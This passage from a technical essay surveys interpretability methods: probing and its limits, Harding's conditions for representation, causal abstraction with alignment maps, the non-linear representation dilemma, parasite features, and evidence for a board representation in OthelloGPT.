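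The two Mamba-2 rows give the clearest evidence, because a new probe was close to guessing and deleting random directions had almost no effect. In the LSTM, a new probe was still right 86% of the time, although the network had lost almost all its accuracy. By the study's own argument, that loss does not show that the network needs the variable, because the variable is still there. For brackets, removing 100 random directions was also very harmful. The contrast is clearer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% of its accuracy when the probe's directions were removed and 4% when random ones were.

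The large losses on the first two tasks are also unsurprising, because the probed variable is the answer that the network has to give, and most of these tests took place at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and a linear output remain. Removing everything that a linear reader can use from that layer should ruin the output almost automatically. In one Mamba run, however, a new probe fell to chance but the network's performance did not drop, perhaps because the normalisation step could still use a non-linear trace. The study's warning about single directions is therefore stronger than its evidence that the networks use what the probes read.

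Larger networks store variables more redundantly. In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, removing up to 256 directions reduced a new probe to chance accuracy in only 4 of 16 runs. The study also found that the layer where a variable is easiest to read may not be the one where deleting the probe's direction does the most harm. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer, at 99%, but deleting its direction there lowered performance by 0.7 points, compared with 46 points four layers earlier.

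Training another probe after each deletion takes little compute and would show when the deletion had removed nothing. It cannot show that a deletion is complete, because the new probe, like the old one, may miss a non-linear trace.

### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists faced this problem before researchers probed language models. Ritchie and colleagues criticise what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They reject its defenders' assumption that the brain can use whatever a linear classifier can read, because such classifiers exploit any information that improves their predictions, whether or not the brain can use it.

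In their best example, the dictum gives the right answer. Primary visual cortex does represent the orientation of lines, and classifiers can decode orientation from brain scans of it. But the scans are too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that code for orientation, and nobody is sure why the decoding works. It may depend on uneven sampling of the columns, on large-scale biases in the region's map of the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the pattern. The classifier may therefore be reading something other than the code the brain uses. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* demonstrates a similar mismatch in a simulation that decoded binary codes for numbers from features of their decimal form. Decoding needs only a systematic mapping between two formats, which can otherwise be quite different.

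Failure to decode information is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Single-neuron recordings show that one region of the macaque brain strongly represents face identity, but classifiers could not decode identity from scans of that region.

Decoded information can predict behaviour without affecting it. If b matches a 90% of the time in the network with two coin flips, the idle activation predicts the output with 90% accuracy but has no effect on it. Ritchie and colleagues prefer studies that use a psychological model to connect the structure of brain activity to behaviour. For example, people categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from the classifier's boundary, as a standard model of perceptual decisions predicts. Ritchie and colleagues consider such results promising but say they do not settle what the brain represents. Researchers who study artificial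 networks can change activations at will, so they have less reason to rely on correlations.

### Three conditions for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns the philosophical debate into experiments. Harding proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property of the input.

| Condition | Experiment | Result that supports it |
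|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | Train a probe | The probe predicts the property on new inputs |
| Use: the network uses that information for its task | Make the property harder to read, leaving other properties alone | The output gets worse in the way that losing this property should cause |
| Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property | Where the network makes a mistake, change the activations to indicate the true value | The output improves |

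Harding calls the conditions building blocks for a theory of representation and does not present them as a strict definition. The second one takes the most work to state. Nobody knows how the later layers read a property, so Harding uses a set of probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention a(h) on the activations h must make each successful probe g in that set less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

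where H is the entropy of the probe's prediction. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Finally, the output must get worse in an expected way. Suppose that a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If it relies on knowing that the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two closer to even. A switch to "was" and "were" in the same 99-to-1 ratio would be a change for some other reason.

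Amnesic probing only approximates this test. It uses only linear probes, and it doesn't protect other properties that may share directions with the one it removes. Harding notes that some properties must overlap if there are more properties than dimensions. BERT's trouble with conjunctions is the kind of expected damage Harding asks for, but the result for dependency labels is not.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT taking "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, a researcher would shift the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without disturbing anything else. If the explanation is correct, BERT should become more confident that the sentence is grammatical. Deleting directions, as in amnesic probing, cannot test this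 because it erases information without correcting it. Other experiments do change a property's value, either by copying activations from another input, as *Refit the Probe* does in a separate test, or by editing the representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello.

The third test, correction, can also show that a network uses an activation. Correcting an unused activation cannot improve the output, so a network that passes the test must be responding to what the researcher changed.

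Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects misrepresentation as a test, because representing or misrepresenting something does not explain success or failure by itself. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* goes further than Harding and requires the system's own organisation to treat the mismatch as a failure, whereas Harding defines success by the researcher's chosen task. Harding's version seems sufficient for finding out why a model made a mistake, and it has the advantage that researchers can carry it out.

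### What a good probe score is worth

Defenders of probes usually reply that carrying information is a large part of what it means to represent something. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on informational theories of representation, which have a long history in philosophy, successful probes are relevant evidence that a language model represents the world. Ritchie and colleagues grant that decoding can support such a claim alongside other evidence, and object only to treating it as sufficient.

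How strongly a successful probe supports the claim that a network uses a property depends on how many unused properties probes can also read. Suppose linear probes can read 95% of the properties a network uses and 80% of those it does not. A successful probe then multiplies the odds that the network uses the property by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while a failed one multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. This is one way to understand Ravichander and colleagues' remark that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one. But the xor network can use T even when a linear probe finds nothing, so Elazar and colleagues go too far when they say that a network cannot use information if a probe for it does no better than chance.

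Probes also help researchers decide where to intervene. Harding recommends restricting a probe's power until it succeeds at only some layers, then testing those layers first. *Refit the Probe* found a mismatch between readable and fragile layers, which suggests also testing the layers next to those where the probe succeeds.

For some purposes, it does not matter whether the network uses the information. Shen and colleagues give the example of a speech model whose activations may reveal who is speaking. If they do, someone who obtains the activations can identify the speaker even if no later layer uses that information. A probe measures this risk directly.

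## Do causal tests avoid the problem of over-powerful decoders?

A powerful enough probe can compute a variable that the network itself never computed. Causal tests can have a similar problem, even though they measure the network's own output, which a probe can't change. To intervene on a variable in a trained network, researchers first have to decide which part of the activations represents it, and they usually train a function to make that choice. This function reads activations as a probe does, and it also writes new ones. If it is powerful enough, it can carry out the algorithm being tested for, and almost any network will pass the test.

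### Swapping parts between two runs

Causal abstraction is a framework for deciding whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, introduce it with a circuit that has four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

Each step is an XNOR gate, the negation of XOR. The circuit takes two pairs of items and computes whether the items match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists use this task to test abstract reasoning. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

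Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements the circuit. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copy the activations of the part that is supposed to correspond to B₁ from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. Then they make the same swap in the circuit. If the outputs of the network and the circuit agree for every pair of inputs and every matched part, the network counts as implementing the circuit.

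Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built network in which two neurons together stand for B₁:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The two neurons are equal exactly when the first two inputs match. Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, and later layers compare the results. Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the source is (0, 1, 1, 1). In the circuit, copying B₁ from the source changes the output from 1 to 0. In the network, the source gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and copying both into the base run also changes the output from 1 to 0. Copying h₁ alone would change nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.

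In trained networks, variables rarely match separate groups of neurons. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a version of this task, they found no groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂, but after rotating the activations they found groups of coordinates that did. This rotation is an example of an alignment map, an invertible function φ that converts the activations h into new coordinates φ(h). The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between the runs, then uses φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations.

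Researchers usually keep the network's weights fixed and train φ by gradient descent to make the network's output after a swap match the algorithm's. The final score, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of test swaps for which the two outputs match.

### How a map can supply a missing cause

Geiger and colleagues also describe a second circuit that shows what can go wrong. It has two internal variables:

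D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

D₂ = the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step

The output is a copy of D₂, so D₁ has no effect on it. We can re-describe the circuit by setting B₁ = D₁, and B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This mapping is invertible, and B₂ is 1 exactly when A₃ = A₄, as in the first circuit.

Suppose a researcher swaps B₁ and keeps B₂ the same. The conversion back to D₁ and D₂ then has to flip D₂ whenever the source's D₁ differs from the base's. The output changes exactly as the first circuit requires, so every swap succeeds. But D₁ had no effect on the output before the intervention. It looks like a cause only because the alignment map overwrote the answer by flipping D₂.

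Every invertible map leaves mutual information unchanged, but one that mixes variables can change what it means to intervene on them. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider abstractions in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that a re-description is guaranteed to preserve all such abstractions only if it recodes each block separately, apart from reordering the coordinates. In their simplest example, a map replaces x₁ with x₁ xor x₂ and keeps x₂. The instruction "set x₁ to 0" then becomes "copy the second coordinate into the first", which no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value.

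### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that maps of this kind exist for almost any network. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. There are only countably many possible inputs, as there are with text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
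4. The network is big enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

According to the theorem, for any algorithm that solves the same task as the network, some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm perfectly, whichever of the algorithm's variables the researcher swaps.

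The proof builds the map in two stages. The first deals with activations that arise without a swap at the layer in question. There are countably many of these and uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each activation vector its own number in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole vector. Because different inputs have different activations, it also identifies the input, which determines every variable in the algorithm.

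In the second stage, the map sends each new combination of coordinates created by a swap to an activation vector that it has not already used. The combination determines what the algorithm would output after the swap, and the map sends it to a vector that makes the network give the same output. There are always enough unused vectors, because a small change to a vector that clearly favours one output doesn't change that output, so uncountably many vectors produce each output.

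The first stage requires the second assumption, injectivity, because no map could separate two inputs with different values of B₁ if they had the same activations. Transformer language models almost always satisfy this assumption in exact arithmetic. Injectivity therefore allows an unlimited alignment map to find any algorithm, just as it allows an unlimited probe to find everything in the text.

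The map in the proof must encode the algorithm's answer for every combination, and how to make the network produce it. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples.

### Maps that researchers can train

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested maps that gradient descent can learn. Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and did the matching task on short vectors instead of single bits. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that computes B₁ and B₂ fell substantially at the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. With a reversible neural network as the map, accuracy was close to perfect at all three layers. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, on a task with only two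 possible answers.

Their second task was indirect object identification, completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair. The algorithm then outputs the other name. The researchers tried to align this algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters.

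With a non-linear map at the middle layer, accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the theorem, which assumes that the network can, doesn't cover them. The result is possible because a random transformer still preserves the text, and the map only has to identify the repeated name and push the output towards the other one. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align them after training, though less accurately than before.

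Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect even before training, and it remained so throughout. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This suggests that training puts the variable into a format that is easier to read and change.

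Sutter and colleagues say that this pattern inclines them towards linear maps, but that they cannot formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that the network does not use, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The dispute over weak and strong probes has the same structure and also remains unresolved.

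No map worked on one algorithm for the matching task. This algorithm stores the first input vector unchanged and does everything else in a single step. Accuracy stayed at around 50%, although the researchers found no two inputs with the same activations in ten samples of 1.28 million. The non-linear map got more than 99% of its training swaps right when trained on only 1,000, but when trained on 1.28 million it could not get above 55% even on the training data. The map could evidently memorise a short list of cases but was too small to learn the general rule.

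The trained network had also made this rule harder to learn. By the third layer, the closest inputs with the same values of B₁ and B₂ were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different values. The information that distinguishes inputs with the same values was still there, but only in tiny differences. A limit on the map's capacity can therefore rule out some algorithms that the theorem allows. Relying on such a limit would be risky, though, because those algorithms might pass the test with a larger map.

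### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers faced a similar problem long before alignment maps. Early theories held that a physical system implements a program if its successive states can be mapped to the program's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that this makes implementation trivial. For example, a rock passes through a slightly different microscopic state every second, and those states could be labeled as the steps of any program.

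Geiger and colleagues call David Chalmers's 1996 answer compelling. Chalmers divided a program's state into components and required each one to correspond to a part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in circumstances that never arise. A rock fails this test because the labels cover only what did happen to it, not what would have happened if one part had been different.

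Interchange interventions test this kind of counterfactual, but the theorem shows that a suitably re-described network can pass them for any algorithm that solves its task. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. One could save Chalmers's answer by requiring the parts to be actual neurons or groups of neurons. But this would exclude the trained network whose activations needed only a rotation, even though that network seems a good candidate for implementing the circuit. So it seems that some re-descriptions have to be allowed, and the problem is to say which ones.

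Geiger and colleagues also compare the theorem to results such as Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. Each guarantees that a system that performs well has a certain structure, but only because it puts no limits on the mapping used to find that structure.

### Judging maps by what they predict

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the trivial sense of implementation. A researcher can learn how to control the network from even a contrived map, and controlling a system is a large part of explaining it causally. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after more training. They argue that these aims should determine which maps are admissible.

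Suppose a child does the matching task correctly with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, they should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, as long as they can tell the arrows apart. A child who had memorised the answers for shapes and faces would fail. Both explanations fit the child's answers so far, but they predict different results with the arrows.

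Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and others, which used only linear maps, as evidence that this can work for language models. The study found that locating causal variables inside a model helped to predict how well the model would do on altered versions of a task. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira.

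This proposal helps, but it still requires choosing a family of maps. The map in the theorem works for every possible input, so in one sense it generalises perfectly, and the only objection left is that nobody could learn it from a sample. As with probes, what can be learned from a sample depends on the family of maps and the amount of data. Researchers must then decide which learner to use instead of which maps are legitimate, but they can at least investigate the choice of learner by experiment.

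The kind of generalisation tested also matters. The maps that reached 100% on random language models did so on sentences outside their training data, so an ordinary held-out test did not rule them out. But when Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable for which name was repeated.

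Contrived maps are not always hard to find, so the difficulty of training them is not a dependable safeguard. Geiger and colleagues emphasise this difficulty, and it did arise for the algorithm that stores the first input, but non-linear maps easily matched the other algorithms.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can fail too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. In 2025, restricting researchers to these maps had still seemed to prevent at least the worst cases, because a linear map can't act as a lookup table. The failure requires a discriminative direction in the activations, which separates inputs by some property, and a steering direction, which changes the output. An alignment map can join the two into what the paper calls a parasite feature, even if the network never uses the property to control that output.

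Their main example is the false rule that a feminine subject takes a plural verb, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Take a language model that handles English correctly, and add a neuron g that records the subject's gender as −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The new neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose also that an existing direction n controls the verb, which is plural when n is above 0, and that singular subjects give n = −0.5. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

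An alignment map can rotate the two activations by 45 degrees, so that one of the new coordinates is

u = (g + n)/√2

Suppose the base is a sentence about a man, with (g, n) = (−1, −0.5), and the source is the same sentence about a woman, with (1, −0.5). The value of u is √2 higher in the source. Copying it into the base run and rotating back adds 1 to both activations, which gives (0, 0.5). Because n is now above 0, the model produces a plural verb. The reverse swap gives (0, −1.5) and a singular verb. Gender appears to control the verb, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

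A rotation can do this only if the difference in gender is large enough. If g were −0.1 or +0.1, no rotation of these two activations could raise n by more than 0.1, and the verb would stay singular. Other invertible linear maps do not have this limit. A swap of one coordinate under any such map has the form

h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product, r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction that it writes. In a rotation, r and w are the same. In other linear maps they can differ, so the map can read gender from g and write an amplified version of it to n. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5), the small difference of 0.2 in gender raises n by 1, which is enough to make the verb plural.

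Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature whenever the two directions exist and the inputs form clusters so tight that the variation within them, even after the map amplifies it, is too small to change the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Networks often keep readable information that their task does not need, so discriminative directions should be easy to find.

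### Agreement, addition and sentiment

The experiments used a family of maps only slightly larger than the set of rotations. Each map rotated all the activations, then applied a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates.

The researchers first tried to make gender control verb number in three existing language models, without adding a neuron. In Pythia-1B, the new maps had strong effects at many layers, while rotations had weaker, less consistent effects. In Qwen2-1.5B, at the best layer for each kind of map, swaps shifted the odds of a singular or plural verb by a factor of about 17 with the new maps and 8 with rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 for both, so restricting maps to rotations may have given no protection in that model.

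The gender rule is false, because without any swap the models write "is" after "the woman". The experiment didn't penalise this mismatch. When both sentences had subjects of the same gender, it counted a swap as successful if the verb stayed the same, so the map never had to produce the plural verb that the rule requires for every woman. The proof of the theorem also assumes that the network already follows the algorithm on ordinary inputs. Comparing the algorithm with the network's normal behaviour is therefore a simple way to rule out some parasites.

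The second experiment tested addition, where that check does not help. An algorithm that adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one gives the right answers, and Llama-3.1-8B also gives them more than 99% of the time. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If a researcher copies the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 81. Earlier work on a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed this carry variable but failed to find it with rotations, while the slightly larger family of maps succeeded.

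To test whether the same method could also find absurd effects, the researchers then trained maps to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version worked on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 7, so the similar success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses a carry variable at this place. The results don't rule out such a variable, and Sutter and colleagues note that the model might represent one non-linearly.

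They also removed the two coordinates they had found with the carry map. The model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random directions. The model therefore does not depend much on those coordinates. But they acknowledge that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small loss does not prove that the model normally ignores them.

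A third experiment poses the biggest problem for judging maps by how well they generalise. Llama-3.1-8B was given sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and had to classify their sentiment as positive or negative. The answer should depend on the adjectives, but the researchers trained a map to make it depend on the noun, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swaps between the two kinds of noun still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The map worked on new words because it had learned general directions for topic and sentiment, but it linked them in a way that the model does not.

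This differs from the earlier failure with unfamiliar names, where the map did not generalize to new words. A feature can generalize to new words and still be a parasite. Geiger and colleagues' proposal is easier to defend if it requires an algorithm to predict the model's behavior without intervention. The noun rule does not meet this requirement, because the model does not normally judge a sentence by whether it is about food. The carrying algorithm meets it whether or not the map has found a real carry variable, because it predicts the right sums either way.

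### Telling parasites from real features

Sutter and colleagues suggest looking at where inputs lie before any swap. They moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space that each map had found and recorded the model's output at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce matching verbs. For the gender rule and the carry, the property separated the inputs along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, so moving from one group of inputs to the other did not by itself change the output.

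This is useful evidence, but it can't define a parasite. The paper itself says that the two directions need not be at right angles, only causally unrelated in the model's normal operation. It leaves that condition informal but gives signs of it, such as two properties being unrelated in the training data. Gender and verb number in English clearly meet the condition. It is much harder to apply to carrying, where a competent model might well connect the two properties.

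Checking whether a swap produces unusual activations may also fail to detect a parasite. In a related illusion that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, the steering direction is inactive on ordinary inputs, so using it creates activations the model would not normally have. But a parasite's steering direction can be active on ordinary inputs, and the altered activations may look normal.

Researchers could use controls like the test with different numbers more widely. They can train the same family of maps, on the same amount of data, to fit algorithms they know to be false, and also to fit a randomly initialised copy of the network. High accuracy on the proposed algorithm is informative only to the extent that it exceeds accuracy on these controls. This is close to selectivity for probes and has the same weakness, since the result depends on which false algorithms the researcher chooses.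 If the only control for the carry had been a linear map on a random network, researchers might never have discovered that the map could make a carry add 7.

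## What would show that a network has a world model?

The claim that a network has a "world model" may mean that a probe can find the state of the world in the network's activations, that the network uses this state, or that it behaves as if it understood how the world works. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some networks have passed a test for one and failed a test for another. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on small artificial worlds, such as board games and simulated planets, where researchers know the true state at every step.

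### A definition for the inside of a network

In 2025 Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed a definition that concerns only a network's internals. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room, and a camera α turns it into a picture, X. The network's early layers, f₁, turn the picture into activations, Z, and its later layers, f₂, turn the activations into motor commands, Y. The proposed world model M is the robot's position on a floor plan. The activations contain this model if

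g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the room. Here φ works out the position from the room itself and g reads it from the activations, so the equation requires the two answers to agree.

Without limits on g and φ, every network would pass, because one could choose any g and define φ as the output of g. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require both to come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. The class for g might be linear maps or single neurons. For φ, they often have to settle for anything a person can readily describe, a standard they admit is vague. They also accept approximate agreement, since few networks do anything perfectly.

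Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. The model is *learned* if it cannot be read from the input by a comparably simple function, meaning that no h in such a class satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)). This rules out a camera that prints the robot's coordinates on every picture, and the Takens example, where successive readings already contained the hidden state.

The model is *emergent* if no simple function h satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z), meaning that no simple function can recover the model from the output. If the network's task were to output the robot's position, we would expect to find the position represented just before the output.

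The model is *causal* if it determines some aspect a of the output:

a(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

The aspect has to vary from input to input. It might be, for example, whether the robot turns left. If M determines the whole output, the model is causally complete. The causal condition excludes information that a probe can read but the later layers don't use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive, and fixing that neuron at 0 or 1 made the network write negative or positive text. The neuron did not determine the next character, so this was a causal model but not a complete one.

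The causal equation can hold on every real input even if the probe reads one copy of a variable and the later layers use only a different copy. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing activations that the network would not produce by itself. Without such a test, the condition would establish only a correlation.

Under the 2025 definition, a record of the current state is enough, and the network does not have to work out what would happen if it acted. In reinforcement learning, "world model" usually means something that also predicts the effects of actions, and some networks seem to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network behind the chess program Leela represents the best moves later in the game, and that its choice of move depends on them in some positions. This is evidence of more than the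 2025 definition requires.

### Reading an Othello board

The best-known test case is Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 and D3, and the network had to predict the next one without any description of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

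The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the current player's point of view.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% |
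| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 0.4% |

Li, Hopkins and colleagues had concluded from the first two results that the network represented the board non-linearly. The third result shows that the representation is linear, but it encodes whether each disc belongs to the current player instead of the disc's colour. Ownership is more useful than colour because OthelloGPT predicts moves for both sides. A disc's colour is the xor of whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player has. As in the xor network, a linear reader can find both facts and still be unable to combine them to get the colour.

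The linear probe's poor score fits this explanation. About 47% of squares were occupied, so a probe that found every empty square but had to guess the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 24% of squares. The original linear probe was wrong on 20.4%, and Nanda and colleagues got 25% with the same labels. The probe with a hidden layer could compute the xor itself, so its 1.7% error rate is partly due to the probe's own computation.

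OthelloGPT's board meets the "learned" condition only in part. A square is occupied if it started with a disc or if its token has already appeared, so a linear function of the input can separate empty squares from occupied ones, as Li, Hopkins and colleagues pointed out. Tracking who owns each disc after many captures is harder. On networks with random weights, both of the original kinds of probe were wrong at least 25% of the time, about the error rate expected from identifying only the empty squares. Training evidently made ownership much easier for probes to read.

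Whether the board is emergent is more disputed. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, say that most of the board can be recovered from the list of legal moves the network has to produce. If so, the task nearly requires the network to output the board. But a move is legal if it traps discs in any one of up to eight directions, and the list doesn't show which discs those are. A simple probe of the output would probably miss much of the board, even though the network needs a good deal of information about the board to produce the list.

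To test the causal condition, researchers changed the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the network predicted the moves that were legal on that board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move in the top ten takes the place of a legal one, so one wrong choice adds 2 to the score.

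| Change to the board | Method | Average errors | Errors with activations unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, in a position that can occur | Gradient descent using the hidden-layer probe | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Flip a disc, in a position that cannot occur | Gradient descent using the hidden-layer probe | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Flip a disc | Add a linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Empty a square | Add a linear probe's direction | 0.02 | 2.73 |

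After Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a single direction, the network made about one wrong choice per twenty cases. Positions that cannot occur in play are especially informative because no game in the network's training data led to them. A parasite feature is also less likely here than with a trained alignment map, because the researchers trained these probes to match the board, not to change the output.

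These edits involved several layers. Edits with the hidden-layer probe worked best when they changed five consecutive layers, and Nanda and colleagues added their directions at every layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that editing one layer at the latest move leaves the old board in the activations for earlier moves, and later layers can restore it from there. They treat the edits as a series of interventions on the same world model, which the network builds up and uses in many places.

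### A board made from many small rules

OthelloGPT's internal representation of the board does not fully explain its moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the first layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right and the first at which the network's legal moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Yet editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

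Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* describes a 2024 project in which student researchers studied how OthelloGPT computes the board. They concluded that it probably combines many rules, each limited to a small part of the board. One neuron, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule ignores the colour of the discs, but a move to A4 captures B4 and C4 only if both held the other player's discs and the unbroken line of those discs ended at one of the mover's own. The rule can therefore be wrong when A4 was legal because of some other line, and other neurons have to correct it.

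Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicted its neuron's activity from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the latest captures. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal.

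The researchers then switched off the neurons linked to one pattern. For squares away from the centre, the network's probability for the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with only 8% where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore matter for the patterns they detect, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues infer that the network also has other mechanisms, and cite work from 2025 on circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move without local rules of this kind.

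These findings are compatible with the 2025 definition, which concerns the state a network represents, not how it computes that state. They even support the claim that the board is an intermediate step, because the trees predicted the neurons' activity from the contents of the squares. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe OthelloGPT as a mixture of a world model and brittle rules.

Mitchell's definition is more demanding: a world model has to capture something causal about the world, but it should also be abstract and efficient to use. Mitchell was unimpressed by the hidden-layer probes, then tried with collaborators to refute Nanda and colleagues' linear result and failed. But Mitchell compares a large collection of local rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted well without giving a simple account of the planets, and doubts that the network could adapt to a 10-by-10 board. The experiments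 therefore show that OthelloGPT has a world model by the less demanding definition, but leave open whether it has one by Mitchell's.

Two later studies looked for structure across the whole board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision. The models had learned very similar features, so the result does not depend on one network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate probes for each square can decode the board without capturing that squares and colours are distinct concepts. Accurate probes would still find "D3 is mine" and "D4 is mine" if these were 2 of 64 unrelated facts.

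### Good directions, bad map

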